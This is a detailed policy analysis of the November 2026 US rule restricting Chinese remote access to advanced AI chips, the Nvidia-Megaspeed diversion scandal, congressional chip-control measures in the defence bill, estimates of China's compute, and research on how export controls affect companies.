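Republicans lost the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. Thirteen days later BIS filed a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. BIS had reportedly held back new controls of this kind during the 2025 talks. In December congressional leaders added three more chip measures to the annual defence bill. A scandal at Nvidia broke at about the same time as the election, so it is hard to say what caused the change.

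| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 November | Republicans lose the midterm elections |
| 5 November | Trump approves action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips; BIS files the extension of the Affiliates Rule's suspension |
| 15-16 November | BIS announces and files the remote access rule; Trump leaves for Asia |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect, in the same week that Trump meets Xi in Shenzhen |
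| 24 November | China extends its pause on gallium, germanium and antimony restrictions |
| 8 December | Leaders of the armed services committees release the text of the defence bill |

### Approvals that Commerce did not carry out

Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop*, an Axios article based on six sources, that Trump had already approved action against suspected diversion in May and August 2026, but the Commerce Department did not carry it out. They blame Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS.

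On 5 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why the Commerce Department was resisting the controls. The secretaries of state and defence and the trade representative sided with Bessent. The group then went to see Trump, who phoned Elon Musk for advice. Lutnick warned that the controls "will start a trade war with China", and the others replied that China was already doing what he feared. Trump told them to go ahead. Lutnick offered to draw up options, but six days later Commerce had still not acted.

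A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest. The officials Caputo and Curi quote were critical of Lutnick, so the account may be unfair to him.

Commerce had also done more than the account suggests. At the end of May, BIS issued guidance that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any foreign country needed licences for advanced chips. Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia had been buying Blackwell chips without licences. But BIS described the guidance as clarifying a 2023 requirement, not as a new control.

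In March it was the White House that had resisted new chip rules. Commerce sent it a 129-page draft, and a White House official said the draft did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026). Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that it would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. Lutnick had to sign the draft before it left his department, so he did not oppose every restriction. In November he objected specifically to controls that might provoke China.

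#### The Megaspeed affair

The argument in November was mainly about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped smuggle Nvidia products to China, and that the company has denied wrongdoing.

Caputo and Curi reported that Trump and other officials received a classified memo in May about the relationship. Bessent and others then pressed Commerce to act, but it refused. Reuters reported in *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026) that the allegations became public in early November and that within days several members of Congress were calling for tougher controls and new legislation.

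### What the remote access rule does

Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Blackwell chips and rent them to a company in Beijing.

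Washington may have left this gap open deliberately. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, suggested three possible reasons: renting gave American officials some view of what Chinese technology companies were doing, preserved business for American firms, and left Washington with something to restrict later.

The new rule controls the chips, not the rental of their computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the seller knows the centre will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. If a data centre starts serving such customers after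 receiving its chips, the owner or operator needs a licence.

"Significant" means a combined performance score of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the rule applies to a data centre that rents more than about 760 of them to Chinese companies. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing 900 H200s between two linked buildings.

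The threshold is low enough to affect serious training. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model have a combined score of about 32 million. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. That would be enough to run a model, because different data centres can serve different users, but training a large model requires chips that constantly exchange results. The rule is therefore likely to hinder training models more than running them.

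#### The five added countries and the exemptions

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to most customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even those with no ties to China. BIS considers these countries more likely than others to be used as routes to China. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS warns in the rule that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

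American companies do not need this licence for chips they use in the five countries, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia, for example, could receive chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor. Microsoft would still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies from there.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these do not pose the same security threat. But a company can use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night, and BIS has few ways to check which it is doing.

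BIS narrowed the ways chip factories can show that a customer's design falls below the limits, which makes it harder for Chinese designers to get advanced chips made in third countries.

The rule also formally ends Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement and its control on model weights. Adding only five countries should cause less friction with friendly governments, although smugglers can move to a country not on the list.

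#### What the rule leaves to officials

Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one after that date face "future export restrictions". Lawyers may dispute how far this obligation extends. Morrison Foerster called some of the rule's claims about the legal status of existing arrangements "contestable".

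Because BIS will review applications case by case, it could refuse nearly all of them or approve them generously without changing the rule. The 90-day deadline falls about five weeks after the trade truce is due to end on 10 January, so the two governments will be negotiating while BIS decides the first applications. Washington could quietly offer Beijing generous approvals in those talks.

The rule sets no condition that Beijing could meet to have it lifted. It cites cyber-espionage and weapons development, among other risks, and describes the new licence requirement as an extension of existing controls on sales to Chinese companies. This looks like a policy of denying China access to the chips, although Washington could easily trade some of the restriction away through licensing.

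Enforcement problems may limit the remote access rule's effect more than bargaining does. Chips rented in US data centres are a separate difficulty because they are not exported, and the Carnegie Endowment found that BIS has limited tools to control their use. BIS was also short of staff before the rule increased its work. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) reported licensing delays and staff losses in April.

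### How much computing power China rents or smuggles

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which is about equal to that of an H200.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers started with a figure of nearly 300,000, based on indictments and investigative journalism, then allowed for undetected smuggling. Estimates well above that figure therefore depend on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's computing power.

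Customs data provide a separate check on Epoch AI's estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024-25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. If each chip and its share of a server cost $35,000, the missing $3.2 billion would have paid for about 90,000 chips. The gap does not prove smuggling, because customs offices can record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons. But Malaysia is only one route, and the figure is well within Epoch AI's estimate.

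*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research organisation C4ADS, traces likely routes for chips into China using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. The routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. This kind of evidence shows how chips get through but gives little indication of how many.

China may get more computing power from renting chips remotely than from smuggling them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. This estimate includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Domestic chips and remote access make up most of it.

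The two totals are roughly compatible. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.9 million H100-equivalents from domestic production, legal purchases and smuggling, which would leave about 900,000 of ChinaTalk's total for rented chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays a similar figure from the South China Morning Post of 1 million rented in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The match may be partly coincidental, because the estimates have wide margins and may cover different dates.

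Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting it abroad and another 7% through smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

Washington could deny China far more computing power by closing the rental route than it allowed by licensing the H200, if it enforces the rule. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the two quarters it reported would have paid for at most about 120,000 H200s, assuming $27,000 each. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power is more than five times what that many chips would provide, and the estimate of rented power for 2026 is about eight times as much.

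### Separating the scandal from the election

The scandal explains the timing of the crackdown better than the election does. In the account of the 5 November meeting, officials argued about Megaspeed and the risk of a trade war, and nobody mentioned the election. Bessent and others had been pressing Commerce about Megaspeed since May. When the allegations became public, officials who had done nothing about them had to explain why.

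Neither event fully explains the rule. It is 132 pages long, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), and officials could hardly have drafted all of it in the ten days after Trump's approval. Before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was completing it and that publishing it could help the department answer criticism. Many of the rule's provisions also have little to do with Megaspeed. If officials had wanted only to punish the company, they could have put it on the Entity List.

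Acting may still have been easier after the election, because Chinese retaliation during the campaign could have hurt American farmers and manufacturers. But if Trump had wanted to wait for that reason, he did not need to approve action in May and August. He may have approved it to satisfy one group of advisers and been content to let Lutnick delay, but no source describes such a plan.

The election result probably mattered more than the date. After the Democrats won, the administration could expect more hostile questions from January about why it had not acted sooner. Morrison Foerster mentioned predictions of intense congressional oversight as part of the background to the rule. The scandal gave Congress something to investigate, and the election made a thorough investigation more likely. If only one of them had happened, Commerce might have been able to delay longer.

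### The split in the cabinet

In its press release, BIS took the unusual step of saying that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*, a Washington Post report (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026), quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, as saying the wording suggested that Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line". Bessent had publicly complained that other officials wanted restrictions but "Commerce has the pen".

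Bessent has not consistently supported denial. In 2025 he called the H20 control a negotiating chip. He and Lutnick had also been rivals since late 2024, when both wanted to run the Treasury. Marco Rubio, now secretary of state and national security adviser, has been more consistent. As a senator in 2018, he voted against the defence bill that let ZTE off.

Trump did not clearly take a side, even after his government released the rule. As he left for Asia on 16 November, he said he understood "both sides" and would make a decision. One view, he said, was that the United States should not insult China, and the other was to "do what you have to do". He added that neither was right or wrong. A foreign government or data centre operator could reasonably have concluded that the rule was still open to negotiation.

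Trump was clearer about Huang. Bessent wanted Nvidia to choose its next chief executive from outside the company, but Trump said that bringing Huang back "certainly isn't a bad idea" and then lobbied Nvidia to do so. Its board reinstated Huang later that month. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that Huang's return was "a huge victory" for China because it showed that Trump believed in technology exports, whatever others in Washington wanted.

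The remote access rule took effect in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and by 9 December Washington had not withdrawn it. If Trump planned to bargain with it at the summit, he does not seem to have traded it away there. On 2 December Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, published *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), which compared a future in which Washington bargains over its technology controls with one in which it enforces them strictly. Rhodium thought something in between was more likely.

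### Beijing's response

China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two presidents, and it threatened unspecified countermeasures. The terms the White House published after the Busan meeting contain no promise to stop issuing chip controls. Beijing may have been referring to a private assurance, or it may have thought any major new restriction broke the spirit of the truce. China made a similar complaint about the Affiliates Rule in 2025 and announced its widest mineral controls ten days after that rule took effect.

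This time China did not retaliate. Its pause on restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end on 27 November. It could have let the restrictions return without announcing anything new, but on 24 November it extended the pause. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing 737s, which helped to meet a promise Xi had made in May. Both announcements followed Trump's lobbying for Huang, but The Straits Times found no evidence of a connection, and China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return.

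Beijing had several reasons to wait. It could not yet tell how strictly BIS would enforce the rule, and existing data centres had until February to get licences. Xi was due to see Trump again at the G20 summit in Florida in December and could raise the matter directly. He also wanted stable relations with Washington before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said China was being patient while the United States decided what to do, but still had "many options".

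Some officials in Beijing may not have minded the rule much. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Washington Post that the more influential people there wanted China to stop depending on Nvidia chips altogether. To these officials, losing access to rented Nvidia chips would hurt Chinese AI companies but give those companies another reason to buy from Huawei.

The trade war that Lutnick predicted had not broken out by 9 December, but this is only weak evidence that he was wrong, because the rule had barely begun to affect anyone. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing could still escalate if Washington's next move on chips went further.

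### How Congress tried to bind the president

Trump had supported both sides of the argument and could change his mind again, so members of Congress tried to pass laws that would prevent him from changing some of the controls on his own. In September Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued that AI export policy should be set by legislation rather than in talks between Trump's officials and China that included technology executives.

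A year earlier, Congress had considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the final bill in December, the month Trump approved H200 sales to China. The condition on American shortages in the January 2026 rule was a weaker version of the idea, and BIS can remove it at any time.

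In January 2026, well before the midterms, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS clear authority over rented computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) contrasted the growing interest in such restrictions that month with the reopening of H200 sales. The act is not one of the three measures in the House's final version of the 2027 defence bill.

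#### The Chip Security Act

This bill, led by Republican senator Tom Cotton, would require advanced chips to be able to report their location. Exporters would have to tell the government if a chip went to an unauthorized location or someone tampered with it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026.

Location tracking could help most with smuggling. BIS might learn that chips it had licensed for Malaysia were in Shenzhen, which customs records may reveal only years later. Tracking would help less with renting, because a customer elsewhere can use the chips without moving them from their approved location.

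The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led the September letter warning that the bill would damage trust in American products. Beijing questioned Nvidia over the H20, which suggests that the concern is realistic. According to Roll Call, the AI company Anthropic was an exception to the industry's lobbying against the bills.

#### The AI OVERWATCH Act

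The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this bill in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. That version would have let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. Jim Banks, a Republican, leads the bill in the Senate. The Business Times reported in December that the bill is meant to stop companies from selling chips as capable as Blackwell to China and certain other countries for 18 months or longer.

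If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, its 18-month ban would last until about the end of June 2028, more than six months before Trump's term ends. By then Blackwell would be at least one generation old, and probably more. Trump has said that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips once they are outdated, so the ban could delay such sales without really conflicting with his policy.

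In the meantime, the ban would still stop Trump from offering Blackwell chips to Xi in return for minerals or soybeans, unless the law contained a waiver that let him. The 2024 law on chip exports to Iran had such a waiver, so the wording of any waiver matters as much as the length of the ban. A ban on Blackwell-calibre chips would also leave BIS free to approve or refuse exports of the weaker H200.

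#### The MATCH Act

The Republican senator Pete Ricketts introduced this bill with Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and two other senators. It would require the Commerce and State Departments to work with allied governments to stop manufacturers in adversarial countries from getting chipmaking equipment. If an ally did not adopt suitable controls, American controls would apply to its companies' equipment.

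The MATCH Act would let the Dutch and Japanese governments keep the freedom BIS left them in December 2024 only if they did what Washington wanted. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which still sells its older deep ultraviolet lithography machines to China. American industry groups warned that the bill would damage relations with allies.

The bill might reassure the Netherlands and Japan, because a statute would be harder for Washington to trade away than a BIS rule. But it would also put an American threat against allies into law, giving their companies more reason to remove American parts, as European satellite makers did after 1999.

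China's government said earlier in 2026 that such measures would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order". It has not offered a concession to stop them, and Trump would find it hard to promise to stop them in exchange for one, because he cannot guarantee how Congress will vote.

#### Why the defence bill

Congress passes a defence bill every year, and a president who dislikes one part of it has to veto the whole bill. Trump did so in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. Supporters of controls have usually run into difficulty earlier, when House and Senate negotiators settle the final text. Those negotiators removed the ZTE ban in 2018 and the GAIN AI Act in 2025.

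In 2026 the bills had support before either the election or the scandal. By September, Senate Republicans had agreed to include the Chip Security and MATCH bills in a large package of amendments. The defence bill was stuck until after the elections, so the elections affected its timing whatever the result. In December the bill was still before the outgoing Congress, because the new one does not meet until January.

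The scandal seems to have helped the bills through the final negotiations. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to their inclusion shortly before he questioned Huang in public on 3 December. The Business Times reported that bipartisan criticism of Huang had pushed lawmakers to support the package. Nvidia's lobbying had helped to defeat the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, but after the hearing fewer members would have wanted to be seen helping the company.

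The House passed its original version on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the versions released by the two chambers still differed in places. The text was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to both chambers for final votes, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Congress was on course to pass the three measures within days, but as of 9 December neither chamber had held its final vote.

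## How China's chip industry responded, and whether cutoffs sped it up

Some critics argue that the controls speed up the progress of China's chip industry. The technology analyst Dan Wang concluded in 2025 that, on balance, "American restrictions have accelerated China's innovation drive" (quoted in Liu, Liu and colleagues, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, 2025). CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* argues that since the 1980s, when controls on machine tools drove American toolmakers out of business, Washington has underestimated other countries' ability to find substitutes.

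To test whether the controls sped up China's chip industry, we would need to know what China would have built without them. Nobody can observe that, and growth since 2018 proves little because the industry was already growing. A country can also become more self-sufficient while its chip supply shrinks. Suppose a country imports 90 chips and makes 10, or 10% of its supply. If a ban cuts imports to 10 and domestic output stays the same, the country makes 50% of its supply but has only 20 chips.

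### What China was already building

The Chinese government adopted the goal of a world-leading chip industry in June 2014 and created a national investment fund for chips that September. Under Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in May 2015, Chinese suppliers were to provide 70% of core components and materials by 2025. Many Chinese chip companies are also older than the controls. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, dates from 2000, and CXMT, its largest memory maker, from 2016. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chip for data centres in October 2018, seven months before Washington put the company on the Entity List.

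Beijing has since added two larger funds. The table compares their growth with that of the Chinese economy, before inflation.

| National chip fund | Size, billion yuan | Growth on previous fund | Growth of the economy since previous fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | 139 | | |
| October 2019 | 204 | 47% | about 53% |
| May 2024 | 344 | 69% | about 37% |

The 2019 fund followed the restrictions on ZTE and Huawei, but its size had grown no faster than the economy since the previous fund. The 2024 fund, the first after the October 2022 rules, was larger again, and this time the increase was almost twice as fast as the economy's growth. In January 2025 the 2024 fund helped set up another fund, of 60 billion yuan, for AI companies. This suggests that the later controls led Beijing to spend more than it otherwise would have. But the funds are only part of its support, which also includes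 tax breaks, cheap loans and money from local governments.

The controls probably changed what Chinese companies did more than what the state did. Despite the state's plans of 2014 and 2015, Huawei relied on TSMC, the world's best chipmaker, for its best chips until the 2020 rules cut it off and forced it to work with SMIC. That gave SMIC a demanding customer, which years of subsidies had not done.

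### The supply chain in 2026

#### Chips and the factories that make them

Huawei's main AI chip of 2026 is the Ascend 950. At 8-bit precision it does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. At 4-bit precision, which companies increasingly use to run models, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950, according to Epoch AI.

The 950 also appears to have less computing power than Huawei's previous chip, the 910C. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates the 910C at about 0.76 of an H100 and the 950 at about 0.5, though the comparison is imperfect because it uses 16-bit calculations for the older chip and 8-bit for the newer one. Changes in manufacturing could explain the drop. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC, which had sold Sophgo about $500 million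 of silicon wafers that ended up with Huawei. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and Huawei shrank each of the chip's two pieces of silicon from about 665 to 400 square millimetres.

Smaller pieces help because defects are scattered across a wafer, and a larger piece is more likely to contain one. SMIC does not publish its yields, the share of pieces that are usable, but press reports in early 2025 put Huawei's yield on AI chips at about 40%. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same rate of defects, a piece of 665 square millimetres would have a yield of about 18%, and one of 400 square millimetres about 35%. A wafer also holds about 1.7 times as many of the 400-square-millimetre pieces, so SMIC would get more than three times as many usable ones from each wafer.

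SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. The main reason is lithography. Only ASML sells the most advanced machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and causes more defects. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine but had not yet produced working chips with it. Epoch AI does not expect China to have such machines in production until after 2030.

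#### Memory

High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's output in 2026. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks in late 2024, before the American restrictions took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips that year, using memory from several sources.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
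|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese companies can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and only 16% use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Because of the memory shortage, Huawei designed the 950PR to process users' requests and leave generating the answers to chips with faster memory. Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled memory highly speculative because it is based on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

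Chinese production is growing quickly from a low base. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei will have to share that memory with other Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu.

#### A way around lithography

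Huawei's long-term plan is to stack one layer of circuits on another, which puts more transistors in the same area without better lithography. Huawei reports that stacking raised the density of its 2026 phone chip by 54%. Stacking large AI chips is harder because they run hotter and a defect in either layer can ruin the pair, so Huawei does not plan to sell a stacked Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia expects to sell stacked chips in 2028, with much denser layers.

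The machines that bond the layers together are largely outside the export controls. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of them, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, presented its own bonding machine in March 2026. Huawei's use of stacking is good evidence that controls redirect effort, because the company would have less need to stack its circuits if it could buy denser ones. But Nvidia is also adopting the technique, without export controls pushing it to do so.

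### Why measures of China's progress disagree

Depending on what one counts, China is close to supplying its own AI chips or barely able to compete.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Huawei's AI chips in 2026 as a share of Nvidia's (1.5 million against 5.9 million) | 25% |
| Computing power of those chips (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million) | Under 4% |
| The same, if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 0.5% |
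| Chinese designers' share of the computing power that China buys legally in 2026 | About 90% |
| Ascend 910C chips as a share of all the computing power Chinese companies use | About 25% |

The first three rows are Epoch AI's estimates. Counting chips makes Huawei look stronger than it is, because each of its chips has only a fraction of the computing power of Nvidia's newest. Computing power is a better measure, but it leaves out memory speed, which matters for running models. If Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, they provide the same memory speed per dollar.

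The 90% is a rough calculation. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese-made computing power at 80%, so all Chinese designers together would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the two quarters it reported came to at most about 120,000. The domestic share is high because Washington bars the best foreign chips and Beijing discourages purchases of the others, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese companies would choose freely. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects them to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips has more bugs and poorer documentation.

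The last row includes smuggled and rented chips. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910Cs by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. ChinaTalk estimated the total computing power available to Chinese companies at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. The two figures may not cover the same period, and counting other Chinese chips would raise the domestic share of that total.

Huawei has stopped trying to sell AI chips abroad, a further sign of shortage. Shilov (2026) reported the decision in September in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

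#### Horinger and Colossus 2

In November 2026 Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, or about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated two weeks later, puts the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower Horinger's share to 5.5%.

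Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electricity the buildings could use. They then estimated which Huawei chips were on sale about four months before each building opened, and how many of those chips the electricity could run. This method cannot confirm what is inside the buildings, and their 90% confidence range runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is less than a tenth of the newer figure for Colossus 2.

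China may spread its chips over more sites than the United States does, so comparing one pair of sites doesn't show the gap between the countries. Two other Chinese data centres probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. But China seems to be short of chips rather than buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. China therefore has over 40% of the US capacity across data centres of all kinds, but a far smaller percentage of the US capacity in AI chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when its sixth building should open with Ascend 950 chips.

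#### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The company said one of these chips, the 950DT, was already handling large-scale traffic from real users, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). With requests averaging about 98,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the model typically began to answer in 277 milliseconds and then produced about 138 tokens a second.

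Those are good speeds for a commercial service. DeepSeek also reported that each chip could take in 929,600 tokens a second, but 97.2% of them were text that the system had already processed and saved, so each chip processed about 26,000 new tokens a second.

The release shows that a leading Chinese developer can serve customers on Huawei's newest chip, and other companies can now use the code. It does not show that DeepSeek can train its best models on that chip. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train an earlier model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete the training and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. They say Huawei provides chips that DeepSeek cannot get elsewhere, and in return DeepSeek's engineers make those chips more useful.

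Other developers have moved further from Nvidia. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that Z.ai, which is on the Entity List, has built a very large data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it.

### What happened to companies under controls

Studies of individual companies come closer to showing what would have happened without the controls, because they can compare companies affected by a control with similar ones that were not.

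#### Chinese companies patented more

Liu and colleagues studied a 2007 rule that restricted American exports with possible military uses in China. BIS had proposed to control 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 of them after a review. The researchers compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with companies that had imported only the goods BIS dropped, using customs, company and patent records up to 2013.

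Affected companies' imports of the controlled goods fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from the whole world, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The companies' research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%, relative to the comparison group. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, related patent applications rose by 361%, but from a low base. They went from about one application a year for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11.

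This is the best evidence that controls can cause innovation, but it has weaknesses. When the researchers matched companies more closely, the increase in patents remained statistically significant but the increase in research spending did not. They identified suppliers from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule, so some suppliers may have won their customers by developing a substitute, which would exaggerate the effect. BIS also dropped goods from the rule partly because other countries sold them, so companies importing those goods may have had less reason to innovate whether or not the rule covered them.

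A company can also obtain patents without making competitive products. Sales at the affected companies fell by 3.4%, and the study does not determine whether their innovations made them more productive.

#### They also shrank

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examines what happened to Chinese companies after BIS put them on the Entity List. The three researchers work for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that serves the US government. Of the 1,227 Chinese organisations on the list, 149 had enough financial data to study. The researchers compared these with similar unlisted companies between 2012 and 2024.

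On average, listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. The researchers found no significant effect on profits or on the companies' ability to pay their debts. The revenue loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% after five years, though only companies listed before 2020 had been on the list that long.

The sample includes only companies that reported at least three years of data after their listing, so it misses any that closed quickly and could understate the losses. The results could also overstate them, because a listed company may have moved business to a new subsidiary that was not on the list. That would look like lost revenue even if the group lost nothing. Huawei's revenue grew in the year of its listing, which shows how far a large company can depart from the average.

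Albertson and colleagues also cite four papers that found more patents or research at listed companies. The findings are compatible, because a company that loses a supplier may spend more on research while it sells less.

#### Suppliers gained from their customers' losses

*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) used patents from both countries to measure how far their technologies had grown apart in each field. Chinese companies in fields that were growing apart produced more patents but earned lower profits. SCCEI's *How Does "Decoupling" Affect Firm Performance and Innovation*, a Stanford University summary of an earlier version of the paper, attributes the longer-term loss of productivity to "reinventing the wheel". American companies lost about half as much of their market value as Chinese ones, and their innovation did not detectably change.

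In a later summary, Han and colleagues write that American sanctions hurt the targeted Chinese companies and their customers, but that the targets' Chinese suppliers became more productive and came up with more original inventions. For chips, this would mean losses for Huawei and the AI companies that buy from it, and gains for CXMT and Naura. But their evidence on decoupling covers the first two decades of this century, when American and Chinese technology was growing closer together in most fields, and the two may grow apart for reasons other than sanctions.

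#### American suppliers paid part of the cost

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on one of its lists. Its stock market sample covers 156 suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% more than expected around the time of a listing, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total.

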